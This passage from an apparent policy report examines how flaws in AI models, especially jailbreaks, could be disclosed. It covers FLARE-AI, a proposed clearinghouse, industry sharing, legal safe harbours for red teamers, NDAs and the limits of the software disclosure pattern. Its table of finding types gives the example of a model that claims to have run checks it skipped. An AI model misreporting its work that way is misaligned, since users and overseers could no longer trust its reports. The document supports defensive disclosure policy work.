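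The platform that FLARE-AI connects to is also changing. CISA, which had sponsored VINCE, launched VINCE-NT in September 2026 and planned to transfer active cases over the following weeks. French (2026) reports in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* that the new system will replace the original for coordinated disclosure, but historical case data will remain on VINCE. Neither French nor Poireault mentions FLARE-AI, which an engineer at the Software Engineering Institute connected to the older platform. If new AI cases have to go through VINCE-NT, someone will need to redirect that connection. CISA also describes VINCE-NT as a tool for vulnerabilities that may receive a CVE number, which could exclude many AI flaws.

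### The proposed clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave see FLARE-AI as a step towards a larger institution, a clearinghouse for flaws in released models. It would accept reports all year from users and researchers whose identities it had checked, and grade the reports on a common scale. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. Once the embargo ended, it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund financed by the developers, and release statistics on how often jailbreaks occur and how long each model's developer takes to fix them.

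A clearinghouse would differ most from FLARE-AI after a report is delivered. FLARE-AI leaves the researcher to follow up with all three developers, and it does not keep the records needed to compare their response times. A clearinghouse could track all three cases, help the developers exchange fixes, and tell the researcher when the embargo had ended. If it had the access and expertise to test every model itself, the researcher would not have to.

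Checking identities would deter people who want to use the clearinghouse to collect or test attacks, but it would also exclude researchers who will report only anonymously. FLARE-AI's designers made contact details optional because they saw mandatory ones as a barrier. A clearinghouse could accept anonymous reports but reserve payment and any access to other reports for people it had vetted.

The clearinghouse would also have to decide which flaws need an embargo. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks. It requires these vulnerabilities to have a specific and feasible fix, and puts most problems with model behaviour in a separate class. A similar division would let the clearinghouse accept reports of bias or bad medical advice without keeping them secret for months while developers looked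 for a remedy.

### The developers' own exchange

Large developers already have a private channel for sharing jailbreaks. In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, signed an agreement to exchange safety information. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the agreement as voluntary. It covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats from people trying to access or manipulate models, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm (the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*). The forum provides legal and technical arrangements that keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.

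The forum reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors. Both can be right, since outsiders cannot see a confidential exchange. However, the forum does not say in its progress update how many jailbreaks the members shared, how quickly, or whether anyone fixed a model as a result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to use the channel heavily and to publish how much they use it.

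In June 2026 the forum's six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director's testimony to Congress (Meserole, 2026). SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers were not members, although the forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers. An independent researcher cannot submit a jailbreak to the exchange directly, and the agreement sets no publication date for the finder. The exchange could get a fix to other companies quickly, which is the most urgent part of coordination, but only if the company that received the report chooses to share it.

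### A store of jailbreaks as a target

A clearinghouse that held working jailbreaks for every major model would attract attackers. Anyone who broke in could skip most of the hard work of finding universal jailbreaks. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that centralising information about unfixed flaws creates a target, and that people could abuse a system for distributing it.

FLARE-AI reduces this danger by not storing reports centrally, but every recipient still gets a copy, and each copy adds to the risk of a leak. A researcher who sends a dangerous prompt to a dozen organisations is relying on the security of the weakest one. A sensible default for CBRN and cyber jailbreaks would be to send the full prompt only to developers and a description to everyone else.

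A clearinghouse could not avoid storage so easily. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to host shared data for training the filters that block jailbreaks, and attackers could use this data too. But the Frontier Model Forum's members already exchange such data, so it would exist even without a clearinghouse. The added risk comes mainly from storing more developers' weaknesses in one place. Keeping each developer's unfixed jailbreaks separate, and sharing only those that affect a second model, would limit what one break-in could reveal.

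### Who sorts the reports

Checking a report takes more work than sending one. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, thinks FLARE-AI could be useful to many developers but expects a flood of reports, many of them minor (Knight, 2026, *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*). Security researchers whom the designers consulted expected people to report the same jailbreak many times with slightly different wording. They suggested software that recognises similar reports, but the paper does not list this among the major changes made after the consultation.

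Software maintainers already have this problem. Valsorda (2026), who has led the security team for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that language models now find bugs so easily that the hard part is deciding which ones are real. Valsorda adds that outsiders without an established relationship cannot help much with this. The reports maintainers receive are then worth about as much as a model's unchecked output, which they can produce themselves.

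The argument applies only partly to AI models. A developer can also use AI to search for jailbreaks in its own model, so it may learn little from an average outside report. But a jailbreak that already works against the released model is evidence that the internal search missed something. Checking a jailbreak can take more work than checking a software bug, because it may take a chemist or a biologist to judge whether a dangerous-looking answer would help someone cause harm.

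The work of triage is a stronger objection to a system that only forwards reports than to a clearinghouse. FLARE-AI saves the researcher a day of filling in forms, but if 12 organisations receive the report, each may have to check it separately. A clearinghouse could check it once and send all 12 the result. It would need a budget and specialists, and CERT/CC already turns away some valid software reports because it lacks staff.

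The US government's Gold Eagle programme, an AI-based clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, has met similar doubts. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government had promised too much, though they thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

### Developers that stay out

No developer has to act on a report from FLARE-AI or join the proposed clearinghouse. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta advised FLARE-AI's designers, and a Google employee co-wrote the paper, but this does not commit the companies to answering reports. Google has said that a disclosure programme is the wrong remedy for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.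 Small developers might stay out because connecting their systems to a shared format costs money that larger companies can more easily spare.

Congress is considering a public reporting scheme, which would also be voluntary. Representatives Ross, Hurd and Beyer introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 18 June. Knight reports that members of the FLARE-AI group were consulted on the bill, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop reporting standards and maintain a central database. The Office of Rep. Deborah Ross presents it as a way for developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models. Under Ross's substitute text, NIST would consult CISA in running the programme. Government backing would give a reporting scheme some of the authority that Chowdhury thinks it needs, but developers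 could still choose not to report.

In software, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can publish without a vendor's cooperation. An AI clearinghouse with the same power could publish a high-level account that named the unresponsive developer and left out the prompt. FLARE-AI does not have this power, and an exchange run by developers is unlikely to use it against its members. If developers funded the clearinghouse, its rules would have to guarantee in advance that reports would be published. Otherwise, a company could threaten to withdraw its money when an embarrassing report was due.

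Publishing a vulnerability would not fix a hosted model, and for a model that anyone can download, there may be nobody to notify about the modified copies already in circulation. In both cases, a coordinator could at least warn the businesses that use the model. A report sent only to the original developer might never reach them.

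## The case for legal protection of outside testers

Shared reporting depends on people willing to test models and report what they find. Many have not signed an NDA, but a developer can still suspend their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of service. US hacking and copyright laws may add to the risk. In March 2024 a group of researchers asked AI companies to promise not to punish good-faith testing. Several companies had already made such a promise for ordinary security research, but few have extended it to jailbreaks.

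### Why testers without an NDA stay silent

AI developers generally forbid users, in their usage policies, to draw harmful output from a model, and their terms of service let them close violators' accounts or sue them. The companies wrote these rules to stop abuse, but researchers who test whether a model will give dangerous help also break them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the published research on jailbreaks.

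The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was studying whether its image generator plagiarised other people's work, and gave no warning or reason. Without refunds, such suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars, and a company may also block the user's credit card and email address.

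Some researchers hold back before anyone punishes them, sharing findings only with close contacts or choosing milder subjects than the ones that worry them most. In a talk with the same title as the paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that researchers may fear hurting their chances of a job at the company they test. Much of this evidence comes from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues. The paper acknowledges that its sample leaves out people who were too worried to start, and that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

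*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), published in July 2026 by the legal publication Lawfare, draws on interviews with dozens of computer science researchers in the United States and Britain, and with lawyers and other professionals who had together helped thousands of researchers. Participants mentioned contract law far more than any other legal risk, because essential research often risks breaching the terms of service of the system under study. The main US anti-hacking law and US copyright law came next, followed by defamation, Britain's Computer Misuse Act and fraud. A researcher who opens a test account with false details can be accused of fraud.

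Participants described abandoning projects, avoiding whole subjects and withholding results. Some were "stockpiling", or finding vulnerabilities and telling nobody. One had turned down a large sum from a stranger who wanted to buy the stockpile and the researcher's silence, but admitted being tempted. Stockpiling is worse than either an embargo or early publication because the vendor cannot fix flaws it does not know about, and a thief or blackmailer might still obtain them.

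A legal threat can do damage even if the case behind it is weak. Participants found threats costly and disruptive whether or not anyone followed through. One lawyer said that appearing on a client's behalf was often enough to make a vendor back down, which suggests that a tester without a lawyer is much worse off. University researchers could not always count on their employer's lawyers, whose job is to protect the university.

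The study is qualitative, so it cannot show how common any of this is, and its participants worked on many kinds of computer systems. But contracts probably matter even more for AI, because anyone who tests a hosted model must accept the developer's terms to get an account. Longpre and colleagues noted that much red teaming concentrated on Meta's Llama models partly because researchers could download them and didn't risk losing an account.

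### The anti-hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US law from 1986, forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed their authorised access. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. A developer could argue that a researcher who made its model behave in a forbidden way had exceeded authorised access, although Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the law's application to attacks on AI models is complicated. They note that when the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself in a copyright case, not suing a safety researcher, but its allegation shows that a developer may describe unwelcome testing as hacking.

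In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors they should not charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The department's definition covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, who take care to avoid harm, and who use what they learn primarily to promote security or safety.

The policy gives AI testers limited help. It binds only prosecutors, so a company can still sue. It covers security research, which may not include tests for racial bias or bad medical advice. A future administration could also withdraw it. Pisaniello and colleagues found that researchers doubted whether recent improvements would last, since many rest on informal decisions or non-binding guidance. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the department was later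 exploring protection for people who disclose AI flaws.

### What the Copyright Office decided

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software is often copyrighted, so the ban can apply to someone who bypasses a program's protections to test it. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. One exemption already covered good-faith security research, but AI researchers were unsure whether it would protect testing for discrimination or sexual imagery.

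For the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and several academics, some of whom had co-written the safe harbour paper, asked the Office to widen it to cover "trustworthiness" research on all kinds of harmful output. They argued that account requirements, limits on the number of requests and the models' own safeguards hindered researchers, and that fear of legal action made this worse.

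The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to stress the value of such research. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that NTIA, which had earlier surveyed security researchers, supported an exemption. Opponents included the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which feared the exemption would extend to any player with an AI component. A group of copyright owners also argued that the researchers had targeted the wrong obstacle, because the platforms' terms of service were stopping them.

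The Register, Shira Perlmutter, largely agreed with that last argument. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she considered each barrier separately. She accepted that the research was important and probably did not infringe copyright, but recommended refusing the exemption because section 1201 did not appear to forbid the research.

A login system controls access to a work, and a researcher who hacked through one could break the law. But the researchers were describing people who open a new account after a ban, and most courts that have considered the point have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even without permission. A rate limit does not control access in the legal sense, because it only requires users to slow down. A model's safeguards don't either, because they let through an almost endless variety of prompts in normal use. The system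 processes a jailbreak prompt like any other, so the tester may defeat the purpose of the safeguards without disabling them.

Perlmutter also found that an exemption would not have solved the researchers' problem, which came from the companies' control of their own platforms. Her report quoted the safe harbour paper's statement that legal protection does not prevent account suspensions. The Librarian adopted regulations based on her recommendation, effective 28 October 2024 (Library of Congress, 2024). IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that Suzy Wilson, a Copyright Office official, stressed that the refusal was not a judgement on "the underlying policy around the proposed research".

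The refusal still gave testers some protection. The Hacking Policy Council had asked the Copyright Office to confirm that common red-teaming methods do not violate section 1201, and it got most of what it wanted. A tester whom a company threatens under that section can now cite the Office's reasoning, though this is weaker protection than an exemption. The Office described the evidence before it as thin, so different facts might lead to a different answer, and it explicitly did not approve of opening new accounts after a ban. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that someone who broke encryption to study an AI system for a reason other than security could still be liable.

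According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Register intends in the current round to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which needs a fuller review. The security research exemption should therefore continue until October 2030. Supporters of new exemptions have until 7 December 2026 to file their first comments. Even if AI researchers won a new exemption in this round, a developer could still close their accounts.

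### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues wanted the companies themselves to remove both threats. Under the legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. The developer treats the research as authorised under the CFAA, makes no claim under the DMCA, and waives any terms of use that would forbid the work. If someone else sues the researcher, the developer makes it known that the research was done in good faith.

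Under the technical safe harbour, the developer makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and restores any that it suspends by mistake. It also agrees not to limit research merely because the results might hurt the company.

In return, researchers take on the same duties under both safe harbours. They test only the systems that the policy covers, and avoid disrupting them or harming other users. If they come across other people's data, they stop, report it and delete their copies. They report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for a period agreed in advance, usually 90 days, or for as long as publishing them would be illegal. The proposal takes its deadline from software disclosure, but covers any behaviour that a developer's usage policy forbids, including jailbreaks.

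When the proposal was made, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" in their security research policies to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. This makes the promise of protection least reliable after a finding that embarrasses the company, which is when a tester most needs it. Under the proposal, good faith would depend on whether the tester had followed the published rules, and the tester could argue in court that they had if necessary.

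Courts are too slow to help a researcher whose account has been suspended, so "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" suggests two other routes. A university, a non-profit or the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government programme, could vet researchers in advance. Each organisation would give its researchers access through its own keys, which the developer could trace, and would take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan had played a similar role for researchers who wanted data from Meta's social networks. If a developer refused to share control over access, it could run an appeals process with published criteria and, ideally, independent reviewers. Vetting by outside organisations seems better for dangerous subjects and an appeals process for everything else, although a developer could undermine the vetting by accepting only a few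 friendly partners.

No company can promise testers immunity from criminal law. Producing certain images is a crime in some places, whatever the purpose. The paper leaves that problem to governments.

### What companies have adopted

Before the paper came out, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the paper's authors found the wording ambiguous. The developer Cohere permitted deliberate stress testing and adversarial attacks but made no explicit legal promise, according to the authors' summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Almost a year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. OpenAI's November 2025 disclosure policy does not cover jailbreaks.

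On 20 January 2026, HackerOne launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that any of its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it recognises good-faith AI research as authorised, agrees not to take legal action, grants a limited exemption from its terms of service, and supports the researcher if a third party sues over authorised work. The promise covers only AI systems the company owns or controls. A business that builds a chatbot on another developer's model could therefore protect people who test the chatbot, but could not stop the model's developer from objecting.

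HackerOne's customer guidance, *Safe Harbor*, follows the 2024 proposal on the most disputed point, that a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. If the two disagree, they should look to common practice in security research, and the company cannot withdraw protection because of a later disagreement. HackerOne does not name anyone to settle the matter if they still disagree.

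HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research is optional, whereas its older one for traditional security research is on by default in every new programme. Adopting the AI safe harbour also leaves a programme's scope unchanged. A developer could display the badge and still exclude jailbreaks, which would leave a tester unsure how much protection the badge offered. HackerOne named no adopters of the new safe harbour in its launch announcement. It mentioned Anthropic as a customer, but Anthropic's security bounty relies on its own clause.

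### Anthropic's clause, read closely

The safe harbour in Anthropic's security bounty depends on the company's "sole determination". But Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if a researcher keeps to its guidelines, and a report made before a policy change stays under the old terms. A careful tester who finds an ordinary security bug probably has little to fear.

However, the guidelines leave Anthropic considerable discretion. Researchers must test for the "sole purpose" of finding vulnerabilities and reporting them to Anthropic. Read literally, that could exclude an academic who is also writing a paper, even though Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish. Reports must also be "unconditional" and free of threats. Someone who announces a 90-day disclosure deadline in the first email, as Project Zero does, would not normally consider that a threat, but Anthropic decides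 whether it is one.

Anthropic's clause also requires researchers to comply with all applicable laws. Elazari, a legal scholar who surveyed the terms of dozens of bug bounties, criticised this kind of condition in an article for Tripwire in about 2017. If a company demands compliance with anti-hacking law but never authorises access to its systems, the researcher bears the legal risk. Anthropic's clause has this weakness because it promises not to sue but, unlike Meta's safe harbour, does not declare the research authorised.

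The better software programmes also give researchers more protection when sharing their reports with third parties. When Anthropic shares a report with other companies, it promises not to reveal the researcher's name without consent unless the law requires it. Before GitHub, which hosts software projects, sends even anonymous details to an affected company, it gets the company to commit to not taking legal action against the researcher.

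The biggest gap for red teamers is that the safe harbour may not cover jailbreaks, which the programme excludes. A tester who reports a jailbreak by email, as Anthropic invites people to do, could argue that the safe harbour applies, but Anthropic would decide whether it does. The safe harbour also does not mention account suspension.

| | 2024 proposal | HackerOne's AI safe harbour | Anthropic's security bounty |
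|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Covered | Covered if the programme's scope includes them | Out of scope |
| Research declared authorised | Yes | Yes | No |
| Terms of service waived | Yes, for the research | A limited exemption | No |
| Who judges good faith | Not the company alone | Not the company alone | Anthropic |
| Account suspension | Reasonable efforts to avoid it, with appeals | No specific promise | No promise |
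| Help if a third party sues | Yes | Yes | No promise |

### Would bad actors claim protection?

Longpre and colleagues argue that protection depends on what a person did, not on what they call themselves. A developer might worry that anyone caught extracting weapons instructions would claim to be a researcher, but someone who never reported the flaw, or who used it to cause harm, would have broken the rules and could not rely on the safe harbour.

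There is a good case for the legal half of the proposal. A developer loses very little by promising not to sue people who report flaws to it, and it can still sue those who don't. The threat of a lawsuit also does little to deter a serious attacker. Similarly, one researcher whom Pisaniello and colleagues interviewed said that real adversaries ignore terms of service.

A court can judge a tester's conduct after the event, but this approach works less well for decisions about accounts, because a model answers at once. If a malicious user's account stayed open because the requests looked like research, the user could have the dangerous material long before any review. Developers also rely on account controls as one of their safeguards against CBRN risks, so exempting testers weakens that protection. The paper acknowledges that telling researchers from attackers is the difficult part of a technical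 safe harbour, and that some exemptions may need review in advance.

A developer could reduce the danger by limiting what it promises. It could leave its filters running on a tester's account and agree only not to close the account without a hearing. It could also require vetting for CBRN work, as OpenAI already does for its bio bounty, while letting anyone test for bias or bad medical advice. Few attackers would gain much from protection for those last two kinds of testing, which cover a large share of the flaws that outsiders want to study.

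### The European code of practice

The code of practice for general-purpose AI that the European Commission published in July 2025 contains a stronger promise than any of these company policies. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give a suitable number of independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against those evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. This combines the two safe harbours of the 2024 proposal.

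Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the model, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure. Under the code, a developer may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of a finding, unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase a systemic risk.

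Thirty business days is about six weeks, close to CERT/CC's 45 days. The exception would probably cover the details of a working CBRN jailbreak, and it should. It would be much harder to apply to a bare statement that a jailbreak existed and the developer had fixed it.

The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. It also protects only evaluators whom the developer selects under published criteria, so someone who finds a jailbreak on their own cannot claim its protection. Even so, its signatories have accepted a time limit on secrecy for some outside testers, which weakens any claim that a time limit is unworkable for the rest.

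### Why a safe harbour does not cancel an NDA

Suppose a developer adopts the 2024 proposal in full, and two testers report the same jailbreak on 1 March. One used an ordinary account, and the other joined a private bounty and signed an NDA with no end date. The first tester can publish on 30 May, after the usual 90 days. The proposal protects the second from a lawsuit over the testing, but publishing would still breach the NDA.

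The proposed waiver would not release the second tester from the NDA, because it covers the developer's terms of use and usage policies, which apply to every user, and an NDA is a separate contract. The tester also could not publish and still meet the proposal's condition of staying silent for the period agreed in advance, because the agreed period never ends. HackerOne's exemption likewise concerns terms of service, and the Justice Department's policy governs criminal charges. A copyright exemption would not affect a contract either, as a lawyer for the copyright owners told the Copyright Office in 2024.

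A developer that wanted its safe harbour to help bounty participants would also have to change the NDA. It might be enough to add a sentence stating that the safe harbour overrides the NDA once the disclosure period has ended. Without that change, a legal safe harbour protects testers who stayed outside the private programmes better than those who joined them.

Whistleblower law can override an NDA, but it seldom covers outside testers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars large AI developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Independent contractors are not employees, and people who enter bounties from home are even less so. The act protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and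 certain people inside the company, but not publication. An employee who knew about an unfixed jailbreak might therefore be able to warn the attorney general despite an NDA, but the outsider who found it would have no such right under the act.

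## The case that model hazards do not fit the software pattern

Expiring NDAs, shared reporting and safe harbours borrow from software, where a private report leads to a repair and then to publication. Sceptics doubt that findings about AI models can follow the same path. An early version of this dispute began in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Its critics also reasoned from software. Two master's students rebuilt and published a version of the model, and one of them pointed out that software embargoes often last only about a month, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

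Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against borrowing freely from software vulnerability disclosure. They asked whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. In software, defenders often gain more, because developers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the vulnerability completely, and it spreads automatically. Attackers also might well have found the bug without the publication. They contrasted this with a weakness in master-key systems that a researcher published in 2003. Anyone with the key to one door could work out the master key for the whole building, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system.

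In "The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe concluded that openness probably does less for security in AI than in software. They were writing about research papers and models, not red-team reports, and they expected the balance between helping attackers and helping defenders to vary from case to case.

### Four assumptions behind the embargo

Keeping a finding private for a time and then publishing it makes sense if the finding concerns a discrete defect, the product has an owner who can repair the defect, a test can show that the repair worked, and publishing the details makes the public safer overall.

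The first assumption is doubtful for AI because of how models learn. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, uses the example of a model that sorts pictures of dogs and cats. The model learns a statistical boundary between the two instead of following a rule someone wrote, and it labels each picture according to which side of the boundary it falls on. If a chatbot has learned in a similar way which requests to refuse, a harmful prompt can fall on the wrong side without there being a faulty line of code for an engineer to correct.

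Models are also harder to repair than software, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a July 2022 workshop of security, AI and legal specialists. Retraining a model can be expensive, can make it worse at ordinary tasks, and may not remove the weakness. Nobody can test every possible input. If a company constantly updates its model or adapts copies for different devices, attacks and fixes may not carry over between versions. It can also be unclear what counts as an attack, since sunglasses may defeat a facial recognition system but most people who wear them aren't trying to do that.

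Musser and colleagues expected developers to reduce the risk from such vulnerabilities more often than remove them, and to keep systems with known weaknesses online. The workshop participants nevertheless recommended experimenting with existing security processes for AI, so they evidently thought a process could be useful even if it rarely fixed a vulnerability completely.

### Five kinds of finding

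Reports about AI models vary widely, and the assumptions fail much more for some kinds of report than for others. The table covers models that run on the developer's own servers.

| Finding | A discrete defect | An owner who can repair it | A test of the repair | Details make the public safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug in an AI product | Holds: the fault lies in particular code | Holds: the developer can change the code | Holds: testers can repeat the attack | Holds: defenders can check the patch and learn from the mistake |
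| Narrow jailbreak | Bends: the prompt is specific, but the weakness behind it may be broad | Holds: the developer controls the model and its filters | Bends: testers can retry the prompt but only sample its variants | Bends: other developers can use the prompt, but customers cannot |
| Universal jailbreak that works on several models | Breaks: separately built models share the weakness | Bends: each developer can repair only its own model | Bends: every model needs its own test | Breaks: the prompt endangers every model not yet repaired |
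| Dangerous capability | Breaks: the same skill often has good uses | Bends: the developer can restrict access, but others must protect the targets | Bends: testers can check the restrictions, but not every possible target | Breaks: details can guide attackers, and there may be no patch |
| Harmful tendency, such as deception | Breaks: the behaviour can appear in many situations | Bends: the developer can retrain the model, with uncertain results | Breaks: good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use | Holds: users learn when to distrust the model, and attackers gain little |

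Sceptics have little reason to object to the software pattern for ordinary bugs in AI products, such as those that let an attacker alter a victim's account or steal a model's parameters. Google's AI bounty pays for both kinds, according to SecurityWeek.

A narrow jailbreak, such as a prompt that gets help with one type of cyberattack, still has much in common with a bug. Testing a sample of its variants, as the referee in the model clause would, gives less certainty than a software test but enough to decide whether to publish a high-level account.

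A jailbreak that works on several models differs from a bug in a shared software component in how it can be fixed. Every company that uses the component can install the same fix. Separately built models have no common code to correct, so a filter that protects one may not protect another. Each developer therefore needs private notice and time to make its own repair.

Dangerous capabilities differ from jailbreaks because they can exist even when a model's safeguards work perfectly. Suppose a model can find vulnerabilities in the software that runs a power grid. This skill would be valuable to both the grid's operator and an attacker, and a developer that removed it would take it away from both. Much of the necessary repair would have to be made to the grid, which the developer does not own.

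A harmful tendency is something a model is inclined to do, not just something it is able to do. For instance, testers might find that a model sometimes claims to have run checks it skipped. Retraining could stop this in the tests but not elsewhere. Publishing the details would still help people who rely on the model, because they would know to verify its work, and it would give attackers very little unless they could trigger the behaviour on purpose. Testers might withhold some test questions so that nobody could train a model merely to pass them, but that doesn't justify hiding the result.

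The sceptics are right that nobody may be able to fix a deceptive tendency or prove that a fix worked. But this weakens their case, because early publication is more useful when users have to live with a problem for longer.

### Machine-learning flaws with software numbers

Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) used a thought experiment in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* to explore what would happen if machine learning flaws received CVE numbers, as software vulnerabilities do. All four authors worked at the Software Engineering Institute, the parent of CERT/CC.

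Their first example was gradient descent, a standard way of training a model by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its errors. CERT/CC had already published a note warning that attackers could make classifiers trained in this way give wrong answers. Spring and colleagues followed the flaw through the six stages of vulnerability management:

- **Discovery** would change little, except that many more people would count as finders. Researchers had published more than 1,900 papers on such attacks since 2014.
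- **Intake** would produce a severity score of 10.0, the maximum. The scoring rules assume a reasonable worst case, and someone might use the algorithm in a self-driving car. Spring and colleagues suspected that the scale was unsuitable.
- **Analysis** would be difficult because researchers had no reliable countermeasure, and organisations seldom knew which of their products contained the algorithm.
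- **Coordination** would stall because no list showed which vendors to notify, and the flaw was already public.
- **Disclosure** would set two customs against each other. Academic researchers tended to publish attacks without warning anyone, whereas CVD gives the vendor time first.
- **Response** might leave organisations knowing exactly which systems were vulnerable, with no fix to install. They could still add other protections or decide that a system was not worth the risk.

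A flaw in gradient descent can affect many products, as can a flaw in a shared protocol such as Bluetooth. But nobody owns gradient descent, whereas a standards body is responsible for correcting the protocol. Under the written rules, the gradient descent flaw seemed to qualify for a CVE number. Several people who discussed it at CERT/CC still preferred to list it as a general type of weakness, partly because many organisations have policies that require them to fix anything with a CVE number promptly.

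The second example was a trained model, which is easier to identify because it has a definite version. Other researchers had designed a T-shirt pattern that stopped two popular object detectors from recognising the wearer as a person. Numbering models would create far more entries than numbering algorithms, and every released model would have at least one open entry, because an attacker who knew a model's defences could defeat them. But the advice could be more specific. For example, a site that used such a detector could switch to infrared cameras, which are much harder to fool with a pattern. A public warning could therefore make people safer even if nobody repaired the model.

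Spring and colleagues also mention a vulnerability in Apple's Face ID software that received a CVE number in 2019. Apple fixed it by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple published few details, but the case shows that a company can sometimes repair a learned weakness and announce it in the ordinary way.

The thought experiment predates today's chatbots, and some of its difficulties have eased because a hosted chatbot has an obvious owner, and its users and testers know whom to contact. Jailbreaks still lack a complete fix, which is as much of a problem as it was for image classifiers. Spring and colleagues did not recommend for or against assigning the numbers, but they thought machine-learning researchers and security staff would both gain from working more closely together.

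### Models that anyone can download

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numerical values it learned in training, can run the model without its developer. Some developers release weights, and thieves may copy others. In either case the developer cannot recall or patch the copies.

Releasing a corrected version of a downloadable model does little to prevent misuse. People who run vulnerable software usually want the patch because the flaw puts them in danger. Someone who downloaded a model to help build a weapon would keep the old version, and could also retrain it to remove its refusals.

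Models stay in use for a long time. One of the detectors that the T-shirt defeated had been available since 2016, and Spring and colleagues found that it would be difficult to track all the models related to it. CERT/CC warns that companies may build another organisation's model into a product as an opaque component, and may struggle to update the product if it depends on a specific version of that model. A fix for the original model may also fail on copies that others have adapted.

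The benefit of disclosure depends on who is at risk. Suppose outsiders can manipulate a shop's customer-service chatbot, which runs on a downloaded model. The shop is the victim and wants to know about the flaw. It can add a filter or change models, so a short embargo followed by publication works much as it does in software.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot patch a copy held by someone who intends to misuse it. Attackers can study the weights indefinitely and may make the same discovery themselves. An embargo therefore mainly gives time to those who protect possible targets, such as companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. Testers can do the most good by reporting this kind of danger before release, while the developer can still keep the weights private.

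### Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks

Google left jailbreaks out of its AI bounty because it did not consider a bounty "the right format" for content-related problems. Google's security leadership explained in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) that the feedback tools inside Google's products record the user's context and the model version, which safety staff need to diagnose the behaviour and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training".

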